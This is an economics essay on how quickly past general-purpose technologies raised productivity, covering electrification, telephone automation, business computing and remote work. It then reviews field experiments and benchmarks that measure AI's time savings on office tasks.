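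However, the gains at the mills look too small to explain productivity growth in the 1920s. The electric share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If the share of factories that switched rose by the same amount, and each gained 10%, manufacturing productivity would have risen by about 2.5%. It actually grew by 5.3% a year, or 68% over ten years. Damron estimates a larger gain in output per worker, roughly 25%, for established factories outside textiles, but that would add only about 6%.

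This calculation leaves out two sources of growth that matter in David's account: the move from group drive to unit drive in factories that already had motors, and the building of new factories designed around electric power. Earlier studies that Damron cites, including one of David's own, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing total factor productivity to electrification. By those estimates, at least half of the growth came from something else, so it is misleading to treat the whole surge as a delayed effect of electric power.

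Damron also found that large mills and mills that used steam were more likely to electrify, while mills with water wheels, which cost little to run, were more likely to keep them. A mill's earlier productivity made no difference to when it switched. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. Fiszbein and colleagues, whom Damron cites, found productivity gains near hydroelectric plants in industries that used a lot of energy.

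Most new mills used electricity after 1915. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. Partly because new mills favored electricity, the newer southern industry overtook the older one in New England. In 1929, North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts.

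Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, offer a different explanation for why old factories lasted. In their model, each factory uses the technology of the year it was built and gets better at using it with practice. An owner who replaces the factory loses the knowledge gained through that practice. They used data on how American factories of the 1980s grew as they aged, and found that this learning continues for at least 20 years.

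They then supposed that designs for new factories suddenly began to improve faster in 1869. In the model, productivity growth took 50 years to rise by one percentage point, and the new designs took 46 years to reach half of all output. When they removed learning from the model, the same changes took five and four years. The model also reproduces the rise in steam's share of American factory power from about 50% to 80% between 1869 and 1899, even though inventors had already started to develop electric power. Steam's share rose because existing steam-powered factories kept improving and expanding.

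The result depends on how much of a factory's growth comes from learning, since a factory can also grow by finding more customers. With another research team's lower estimate of learning, productivity growth in the model sped up after only eight years. But the model also implies, in the published version (2007) as well, that a transition will be this slow only if people have already built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology. David has defended the parallel between electric power and computers against skeptics who think the two have little in common. Atkeson and Kehoe's qualification applies even if the two are similar, because the delay depends on how much people know about the technology being replaced.

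### Adoption lags across countries

Two technologies in two countries are a small sample. In 2010, Comin and Hobijn published estimates of adoption lags for 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

The 45-year average adoption lag can't serve as a forecast for office AI. It is measured from invention, when few technologies are profitable, to first arrival in a country. The average also includes many countries that were poor or isolated when the technology appeared. Part of the decline in lags for newer technologies could also reflect how recently they were invented, because in 2010 nobody could have observed a 45-year lag for something invented in 1980.

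Countries that electrify later can do it faster, as David and Wright show. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones. In Japan, many small workshops had no steam engines to write off and went straight from hand tools to machines with electric motors. By 1930, Japanese industry had moved to electric power more completely than American industry had.

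### Did firms wait for something better?

Neither case offers clear evidence that firms put off buying one generation of a technology because they expected a better one. Mill owners kept their water wheels while steam cost more. Many manufacturers bought the intermediate versions of electric power, first using motors to turn line shafts and then using them for group drive. These purchases may have slowed the adoption of unit drive, since a factory with fairly new group drive had equipment worth keeping. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses.

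Some manufacturers did hesitate. An engineer at an 1895 meeting recalled long arguments about whether to install motors at all, but these were about how much power the motors would use. To show that owners were deliberately waiting, historians would need records of what the owners expected, like the evidence Weiss collected from circuit board makers.

Using an electric motor to turn an old line shaft required the least reorganization and brought the smallest gain. The large gains came from unit drive, for which owners often had to rebuild the factory. The electric case therefore also fits poorly with the idea that the product needing the least reorganization brings the largest gain.

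But the first motors also brought little gain because power was a small part of total costs. Remote work is a much larger part, 34% in Barnett's model, so an AI agent that halved the cost of all remote work would save up to 17% even if firms left their workflows unchanged. The comparison with motors is a better guide to tools that help with small tasks than to a drop-in remote worker.

### Sudden by decade, not by year

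American manufacturing productivity rose abruptly when compared decade by decade, but there is little evidence of a more sudden rise. David and Wright had no annual figures for total factor productivity. Their annual figures for output per hour show a decade of fast growth rather than a jump in one or two years, with trend growth rising from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% a year in 1919–29.

Even the break between slow productivity growth in the 1910s and fast growth in the 1920s disappears in averages over longer periods. Atkeson and Kehoe calculate that manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.6% a year in 1869–99, 2.6% in 1899–1929 and 3.3% in 1949–69. Their middle period includes both decades.

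The First World War probably sharpened the contrast. David and Wright suggest that it delayed investment in unit drive and left American factories with more catching up to do afterward. From 1909 to 1929, total factor productivity grew by an average of about 2.7% a year. In Japan, the change was milder, with growth of 2.2% a year in 1908–20 and 4.3% in the 1920s. The British figures for steam cover periods of 20 to 40 years, so they would not show a jump within a few years.

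Office AI could spread faster than electric power did, because firms can install software without putting up a building. Judging by the history, delays are more likely at firms with old systems that still work and staff who know them well. A newly founded insurer would have neither, much like the new mills in North Carolina.

### Technologies that failed

Steam and electric power count as general-purpose technologies because they succeeded, and nobody in 1769 or 1883 could have been sure that they would. Manufacturers who turned down inventions that later failed don't appear in any study of adoption lags, and Comin and Hobijn's average covers only technologies that spread widely. A manager who reads this history alone would wrongly conclude that a promising technology always pays off and that anyone who hesitated was too cautious.

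The selection also affects how long the lags appear, because economists study steam engines and dynamos partly for their puzzling delays, and faster cases attract less attention. British railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the two decades after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830. That was eight times what stationary steam engines had added in the previous three decades, even though those engines had been introduced more than half a century before the railways.

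## The historical record of telephone exchanges, computers and video meetings

Telephone switching, business computing and video meetings resemble office AI more closely than steam engines and factory motors do, because all three handle information. AT&T, long the dominant American telephone company, took decades to automate its exchanges. Computer use coincided with faster national productivity growth for only about ten years. Video meetings spread within weeks but probably had little effect on output.

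### Telephone exchanges

In the early twentieth century, most callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, had invented a machine to do this in 1889. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, which declined it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines why AT&T then took until 1978 to finish automating its exchanges.

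| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents automatic switching |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials show no real savings |
| 1917 | AT&T starts to recommend automatic switching for large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | Dial service reaches 32% of the Bell System |
| 1940 | Dial service reaches 60% of the Bell System |
| 1978 | AT&T automates its last exchange, on an island off California |

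Most of the first 28 years don't count as an adoption lag as defined earlier, because the machines weren't yet worth buying for AT&T. They didn't match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917, and even then the company expected savings mainly in large cities. Majority use came roughly 20 years later. But some independent telephone companies had bought automatic equipment much earlier, especially for small rural exchanges that were hard to staff around the clock.

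AT&T needed automation most in large cities, where the work grew faster than the number of customers. N telephones have N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion. Operators in large cities had to reach more switchboard positions and learn the names of more exchanges. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators.

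The operator's work also affected almost everything else the company did. She timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who had a bad line or didn't know a number. To replace her, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories, different accounting and a staff of mechanics, and sometimes a new building. Customers had to learn to dial. In large cities, telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which callers couldn't enter on a dial that had only digits. AT&T put letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name.

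Feigenbaum and Gross built a model of how such links affect automation. In their model, each of the firm's activities, such as billing, depends on switching. Automating a task lowers its cost, but an activity also costs less when its own task and switching are both manual or both automatic. The table uses invented numbers. An activity costs 100 before any savings, each automated task saves 15, and matching methods save 20.

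| What the firm automates | Cost with links | Cost without links |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 |
| Switching only | 85 | 85 |
| Everything | 50 | 70 |

Without links, the firm gets half of the total saving as soon as it automates switching. With links, automating switching alone leaves it worse off, and it gains only when it automates everything. The links also raise the eventual saving from 30% to 37.5% of costs. A firm with such links may sensibly do nothing for years and then change a great deal at once.

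AT&T used semi-automatic switchboards to connect manual exchanges with automatic ones, and operators still handled long-distance calls. Staffing records fit the idea that automating one task changed the rest of the business. Feigenbaum and Gross used census data on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people to compare telephone employment before and after each city changed to dial service. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. Total telephone employment fell by about 30%.

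If service stayed the same, a 30% cut in staff would mean 43% more calls per worker. The gain could arrive suddenly in any one town. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, a 2022 draft of the study, describes two to three years of preparation followed by a changeover that often took minutes. But AT&T converted one place after another, so if every exchange saved as much labor as these cities did, calls per worker across the whole Bell System would have risen by only about 1% a year in the 1920s and 1930s.

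Small towns were the last to get automatic telephone exchanges. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly automated service in 98% of the 50 largest cities, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Feigenbaum and Gross explain this by the number of possible connections between subscribers. If automation saves a little on each possible connection, an exchange with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much. A town of 2,000 people therefore had to wait until it grew or the equipment improved.

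Automation may also have raised its own returns by attracting more telephone subscribers, who would have made automatic switching even more valuable. In their 2022 draft, the economists found that the number of home telephones grew quickly after a city changed to dial service, although it had not been growing unusually fast before. Over ten years, the average city in that sample gained more than half as many home telephones as it had in 1919. This result is less secure than the one on employment, because AT&T chose which cities to automate and the economists left the result out of the main text of their 2023 revision.

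AT&T may also have automated slowly because it was a regulated monopoly, and a firm with few competitors has less reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy machines, which it could use to justify higher rates. They add that automation lasted from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, under different rules. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how fast competing firms would have automated.

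*Answering the Call of Automation* finds that later generations of young women were no less likely to have a job in cities that automated their telephone exchanges, because clerical and service work grew as operating jobs disappeared. National output therefore gained from both cheaper calls and the work these women did instead.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity surge

Large companies have used computers since the 1950s and 1960s, and for decades the price of computing power fell by 20% or more a year. Even so, American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and stayed slow. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This puzzle became known as Solow's paradox.

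Productivity growth then picked up from about 1995 to 2004. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in a draft of *Computing Productivity*, put it at 2.7% a year for 1995–2000, about double the average of the previous 25 years. They call this multifactor (or total factor) productivity, but the figure is so high that it looks like output per hour. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, writes that output per hour grew roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before slowing.

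An economy keeps the gains from a surge in growth after the surge fades. Nine years of growth at 3%, instead of about 1.35%, would leave output per hour about 16% higher. But someone who expected the faster growth to continue would have badly overestimated growth in the following decade.

Economists disagreed about whether the surge came from making computers or from using them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that Robert Gordon, a prominent skeptic, saw tremendous productivity growth among computer makers but little evidence of any extra growth among the industries that bought computers. His view can fit with a rise in output per hour throughout the economy, as an invented example shows:

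- Computer makers account for 2% of the economy, and their total factor productivity grows by 20% a year. This adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth.
- The computers that other firms own earn 2% of national income. Prices fall by 20% a year while spending stays the same, so the amount of computing power grows by 25% a year. This adds 0.5 points to growth in output per hour.

Together these effects add 0.9 points a year, although no firm outside the computer industry has found a better way of working. Buyers produce more only because they have more equipment. Economists had to look at individual firms to find out whether buyers also became better at using the equipment.

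### Returns that grow over several years

Brynjolfsson and Hitt's published version (2003) covers 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. It subtracts the growth expected from each firm's labor and ordinary equipment, weighted by their shares of costs, from the growth of the firm's output. It then compares the remainder with the growth of the firm's computers.

Over one year, computers earned a normal return, so an extra dollar of computing cost brought roughly an extra dollar of output. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. The estimate in an earlier draft, based on data from 600 firms, was two to five times.

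The two economists think the return rises because firms gradually reorganize around their computers. They cite Diewert and Smith's study of a wholesaler that installed a computer system to track its stock. The firm changed how it handled goods, and its total factor productivity then grew by more than 9% a quarter. It held much less of each product but used the freed space to offer more products, so its total stock hardly changed and didn't reflect the improvement.

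A fivefold return on computers may include the returns on other investments made alongside them. Suppose a firm spends $1 on computers and $4 on training and new procedures, and earns a normal return on all $5. If the firm records only the computers as an investment, they appear to earn five times the normal return. Economists who study national statistics have the same problem with unmeasured investment.

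Errors in the data could also explain part of the pattern. A mistake in recording a firm's computers makes up a larger share of a one-year change than of a seven-year change, so it hides more of the short-run effect. Firms that were growing for other reasons may also have bought more computers. The draft describes several statistical checks for such problems, but the firms did not receive their computers at random.

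The findings still help explain Solow's paradox, because the data end in 1994, before national productivity growth picked up. *Beyond Computation*, by the same economists, concludes that information technology was linked to productivity in firms well before national productivity surged. However, studies of business units in the early 1980s had found no positive contribution from computers. The long lag was therefore only partly a failure of national statistics to capture gains that firms already had.

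### Co-invention

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, argue that users of a computer system have to do some of the inventing themselves. A manufacturer can sell the same machine to a bank and an oil company, but each must work out what to use it for, write or adapt programs, and change people's jobs to match. The economists call this work co-invention.

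One study examined the move away from mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls, bank accounts and reservations. Client-server systems split this work between personal computers on people's desks and shared machines called servers. The new systems were supposed to be easier to use and quicker to change, and in the late 1980s technologists expected companies to switch reasonably fast.

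Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, nearly 60% of all such sites in the United States. They counted a site as having started switching when it added server-type hardware and as having finished when it removed its last mainframe.

| By the end of | Sites that had started | Sites that had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 20% | 0% |
| 1990 | 33% | 2% |
| 1991 | 41% | 4% |
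| 1992 | 48% | 7% |
| 1993 | 54% | 11% |
| 1994 | 60% | 15% |

These shares are approximate. About a fifth of the sites left the survey before 1994, so it missed some later steps. However, some of the new hardware may not have worked as a server, and a stricter definition lowers the share that had started by 1994 to 42%. Either way, the gap between starting and finishing remains large. Most of the growth in server capacity came from sites that already had some.

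Sites that used computers for science and engineering moved first, including oil and chemical companies and makers of electrical equipment. Their programs did heavy calculations for a few specialists, so the change affected few other people's jobs. Banks, insurers, brokers and state and local governments moved last. Their computers handled transactions for hundreds of employees at a time, and many of these organizations could not operate if the system failed. The economists put about 20% of sites in the early group and perhaps 45% in the late one.

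This order made it possible to test several explanations for the delay. If benefits had determined the timing, the organizations with the most complicated systems should have switched first, since they had the most to gain from easier systems, but they switched last. The wait before starting differed by more than 25% between typical scientific sites and sites with standard business programs or complex programs of their own.

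Another theory blamed suppliers such as IBM for locking in their customers. Sites with close ties to a mainframe supplier did tend to start switching to servers later, but they were not clearly slower to remove their last mainframe. Complex sites that wrote much of their own software also started late but did not finish late. If their computer departments had been protecting their own jobs, as some critics claimed, they should have kept resisting after the first servers arrived. The evidence on finishing is weaker because so few sites had finished by 1994.

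Cheaper hardware could not remove the main obstacle. Equipment had typically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a central computing facility's budget, so by the cost-share rule, halving its price would cut the budget by at most about an eighth. The growing market in software, programming tools and people who knew the new systems helped more. As these became easier to obtain, sites that added servers were increasingly likely to reduce their mainframe capacity within the same year instead of running both for longer.

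The study measures only which machines the sites owned, so it cannot show when their productivity rose. But it helps explain why returns took years to appear at the firms Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied, which were going through the same kind of change in the same period.

### Video meetings in 2020

Working from home depended on technology that was already mature when almost everyone began to use it. By 2020 many American households had fast internet connections, and video calls and shared online files worked acceptably well. Davis (2024), in *Work from home, AI, and the labor market*, gives the share of paid workdays that Americans spent at home:

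| Date | Share of paid full workdays at home |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.6% |
| 1995 | 2.2% |
| 2005 | 3.4% |
| 2019 | 7.2% |
| Spring 2020 | Over 50% |
| Early 2024 | About 28% |

Between 1975 and 2019 the share doubled about every 12 years. At that pace it would have reached 28% in the early 2040s, so the pandemic brought the change forward by roughly two decades.

Video meetings are hard to adopt alone. Suppose that learning and maintaining a video setup takes an office worker the equivalent of three hours a month and saves her half an hour for every colleague who also has one. If two of her ten colleagues have one, she saves one hour but spends three, so she doesn't get one. If eight have one, she saves four hours, for a net gain of one hour. A team can therefore go without video meetings for years even though everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

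Lockdowns and fear of infection made nearly everyone switch at the same time. Coordination also helps explain why many people did not switch back. Davis points out that if one member of a five-person team works remotely, the whole team can never meet in person. The same is true if all five work from home one day a week but choose different days. In a March 2024 survey, 40% of work meetings had at least one remote participant.

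Other causes also helped remote work last. Davis stresses that most people were pleasantly surprised by how productive they were at home, that employers had adapted, and that the stigma of working from home had almost vanished. Firms that had already bought laptops and trained their staff couldn't recover those costs by returning to the office. Some of the change would be expected to last under any of these explanations, so its persistence alone can't show how much coordination mattered. In 2023, executives at about 500 firms expected a modest further rise in remote work over five years, despite well-publicized orders to return to the office.

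The sevenfold rise in days worked from home had a much smaller effect on output. Davis cites his review with Barrero and Bloom, which found that a partial shift to remote work often causes no loss of productivity and sometimes brings a gain. Total output in 2020 is a poor guide to this effect because many businesses had closed, a problem that also affects Barnett's use of pandemic data.

A small effect on output makes sense, because a video meeting serves much the same purpose as a meeting in person. Many of the benefits went to workers. On average, Americans said they would give up about 8% of their pay for the option to work from home two or three days a week. Workers value the time they save on commuting, but it doesn't raise output per hour worked, because commuting isn't part of paid hours. Employers also saved on office space and could hire people who lived farther away.

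### Comparing the three changes

| | Telephone exchanges | Business computers | Video meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the lag | About 20 years from AT&T's recommendation to majority use | Decades from first business use to faster national growth; five to seven years for large returns within firms | Decades of slow growth, then a few weeks |
| Main cause | Links to the rest of the firm, and small exchanges that saved little | Co-invention by each user | People had to switch together |
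| Shape of the gain | Sudden in each town, gradual nationally | Gradual within firms, then a national surge of about ten years | A jump in use with little change in output |

Firms have to reorganize work around office AI, a requirement that also slowed the adoption of telephone exchanges and computers. But a capable AI agent might need fewer changes than Strowger's switch did. AT&T had to redesign telephone numbers because the switch could not process exchange names, whereas an agent can read the same forms and letters as the clerk it replaces.

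Coordination between firms seems less important for AI. An insurer can process claims with AI whatever its competitors do, so there is no obvious reason for adoption to jump from 7% to 50% in one spring. Coordination could matter for work that crosses company boundaries. For example, if garages and insurers all used agents that could settle repair estimates with each other, each new user would make the system more useful to the rest.

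Frey doubts that AI will match even the brief surge that came with computers. He argues that a spreadsheet does arithmetic reliably and a search engine finds documents that exist, but AI can produce convincing errors, so people have to spend some of the time they save on checking. As in the chaining model, how much this matters depends on how easy the results are to test. The firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study earned only a normal return on computers in the first year, which suggests that early savings are a poor guide to later ones.

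## Experiments that measure what AI saves on office tasks

Researchers can measure AI's early savings directly by giving it to some workers and not to others. Short tests on a single task often find large savings. For example, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites a study by Peng and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a small job in 56% less time. Savings in ordinary work have mostly been smaller, and one trial found a loss.

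### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines. The workers answered technical questions by online chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. During each chat, an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore. When training the assistant, its developers had given extra weight to chats by the company's best performers.

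The company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Every worker first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people taught these sessions, so colleagues on the same team got the assistant in different months. The economists compared how each worker's results changed after getting the assistant with how results changed for workers who didn't have it at the time.

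Workers with the assistant resolved 0.30 more chats an hour, a gain of 15%, after the economists accounted for differences between workers and for growing experience. The raw gap was 47%, with 2.5 chats an hour for workers who had the assistant and 1.7 for those who never got it, partly because the workers who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand. The average chat became 8.5% shorter, and workers also handled more chats at the same time. The share of problems they solved and customers' satisfaction barely changed.

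Less skilled and less experienced workers gained most, about 30%. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

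Most of the gain appeared in the first month. It grew slightly in the second and then stayed level until the data ended. Workers learned from the assistant, because they were still more productive when a technical fault switched it off than before they had it. But there was no sign of the years-long growth that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found for computers. That growth came with reorganization, whereas this assistant helped people do much the same job as before.

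The company gained more slowly than individual workers did. In an average team, the share of workers with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. If each worker with access gained 15%, the team's output was up by less than 1% in October and by about 10% in January. The assistant already worked, but the two trainers' schedules and a limit on the number of users delayed its rollout.

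Managers chose who got the assistant first, so the rollout was not a randomized experiment. To check for favoritism, the economists replaced each worker's own access date with the date when anyone on the worker's team first got access. With this change, the estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats an hour. A pilot that gave the assistant to about 25 randomly chosen workers produced results similar to the main ones.

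### Email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI model to Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The trial lasted six months at each firm, between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft. The researchers used records from the software rather than workers' memories.

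| Measure | Average before | Change for everyone given Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of email a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week in blocks free of email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Hours of video meetings a week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

The changes in meetings and completed documents are too small to distinguish from zero. The last row measures calendar time, including nights, so the 73 hours saved are about three days out of twelve.

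Regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours on email, or 31%. This estimate is indirect. Based on the table's figures, about 36% of workers became regular users because they were given Copilot. If those workers account for the whole average saving of 1.3 hours, each saved 1.3/0.36, or about 3.6 hours. If occasional users also saved time, the estimate is too high.

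Some of the saving may also come from how the software measures email time. It counts emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one session, and Copilot users dealt with their email in fewer sessions. Someone who checks her inbox less often could therefore appear to save time even if she reads and writes no faster.

Workers used Copilot in video meetings more than anywhere else, for example to get a summary, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues think this is mainly because changing meetings requires coordination. A worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. People may also have got more done in each meeting and so had no reason to shorten it. The economists found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which somewhat weakens this second explanation.

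The trial was a weak test of the coordination explanation. Workers with more colleagues who had Copilot did not spend less time in meetings either. But even in the half of the sample with the most such colleagues, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole team has it.

As in customer support, the saving appeared in the first month and then persisted. Use varied widely between firms; workers with Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at one and 75% at another. A worker's employer predicted use better than industry or earlier work habits did. All of these firms had volunteered for the trial, so even at a willing firm, a license alone does not ensure much use.

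### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, the nonprofit that also measures AI agents' time horizons. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

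The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. People can therefore badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, even right after doing the work.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's range is 2% to 39%, and Lijo's reanalysis of the same data gives 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks are averaged. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%, so it may have sped up most tasks and badly delayed a few.

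In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer AI tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR's February 2026 update reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have changed how long either group took.

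METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

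Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can change the measured saving a lot. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 4% less time with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 4%. Across all ten, AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 36.6, a saving of 35%.

Timing the work also became harder, because some programmers did something else while an AI agent worked on a task and couldn't easily say how many hours each task had taken. Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

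The first trial had some of these problems too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The true slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more people might refuse. Meanwhile, it has turned to surveys, which it calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence (METR, 2026).

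### Tests of whole projects

Other researchers give AI a whole project and ask experts to compare the result with a professional's. These tests measure how often AI does the work acceptably rather than how much time it saves. Two of the best known, both published in 2025, seemed to produce completely contradictory results.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for paying clients. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved missing or unfinished parts, such as a video that stopped early.

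At OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built tasks for 44 occupations out of the typical work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They concluded that the best models were already approaching the quality of experts' work. The table draws on Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
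| Typical work | 3D models, video, audio, web design | Research, reports, spreadsheets |
| Example | Model a set of earbuds and animate five of its features | Write a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

On both tests, the score is the share of tasks on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

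AI has since improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in Anthropic's November 2026 results, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. In the earlier example of a client who tries an agent before hiring a freelancer, the rise from Claude Fable 5's 15.8% in July to 41.3% cuts average human time from 9.4 hours to 6.9.

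Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better test conditions. In the first round, agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. The early scores therefore understated what AI could have done with a better setup.

GDPval's February score of 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, is also out of date, but later results are harder to compare with it. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news digest from mid-2026, reports a top rating of 1861 for that model on GDPval-AA, a version of the test. As Brand and Burnham explain, GDPval-AA compares AI models with one another and leaves out the human work. Its ratings therefore don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

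The two tests' results can both be right because the tests cover different work. An AI system can be good at writing up an insurance claim and bad at animating earbuds. Project length probably matters less. If a 29-hour project were like four GDPval tasks in a row, and the AI had a 74% chance of success on each, it would complete the project about 30% of the time, but the actual score in February was 4%. As described earlier, agents also do no worse on the longer projects within the Remote Labor Index.

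Both tests leave out difficulties that office work often has. They supply all the necessary information at the start and don't let the AI ask the client questions. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that need direct contact with clients, such as customer service, where AI has some of its best-measured gains. Another test, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. The best score on it was 30% in February, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though on a revised version of the test.

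Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even models with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results. Hong reported in late 2026 that six leading models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees, which fits this view.

### From time saved to output

The GDPval paper reports that GPT-5 makes work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviews every result and redoes the failures, saving 11% to 28% of the expert's time. Lijo points out that this is much smaller than the speedup of roughly 100 times that OpenAI cited when it announced GDPval, which excludes the remaining human work. Even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, reviewing its work would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, leaving nearly two hours of human work on a seven-hour task.

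A further part of the time saved on a task does not become a saving for the firm. Suppose an insurance handler works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them on letters and email. The 12 hours is close to the average in the Copilot trial, and the other numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Hours per handler per week | Share of the work week |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves the time spent writing | 6.0 | 15% |
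| Checking the drafts takes back 2.4 hours | 3.6 | 9% |
| Only half of the handlers use AI regularly | 1.8 | 4.5% |
| Half of the freed time goes into extra claims | 0.9 | 2.3% |

Halving the time spent on the task raises the number of claims handled by a little over 2%. Workers might use the rest of the freed time to write friendlier letters or take longer breaks. In the Copilot trial, workers saved an average of 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week, but did not complete noticeably more documents.

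The support workers' saving shrank much less because answering chats was nearly their whole job and another customer was usually waiting. Their 15% gain was measured in problems solved, so it already accounts for the time they spent reading the AI's suggestions. An insurer could expect a similar result from a team that only handles claims intake and has a backlog.

Checking should take less time as AI improves. In Lijo's model, a worker looks for an error until further checking costs more than it is likely to save. The best checking time is

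κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error, q is the share of drafts with an error, R is the time to fix one, and c is the time lost later if nobody catches it. q† is the value of q below which checking isn't worthwhile. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, q† is about 0.85%. The worker should then check each draft for about 12 minutes when 10% contain an error and about 4 minutes when 2% do. While q stays above q†, a better AI system makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the worker checks less.

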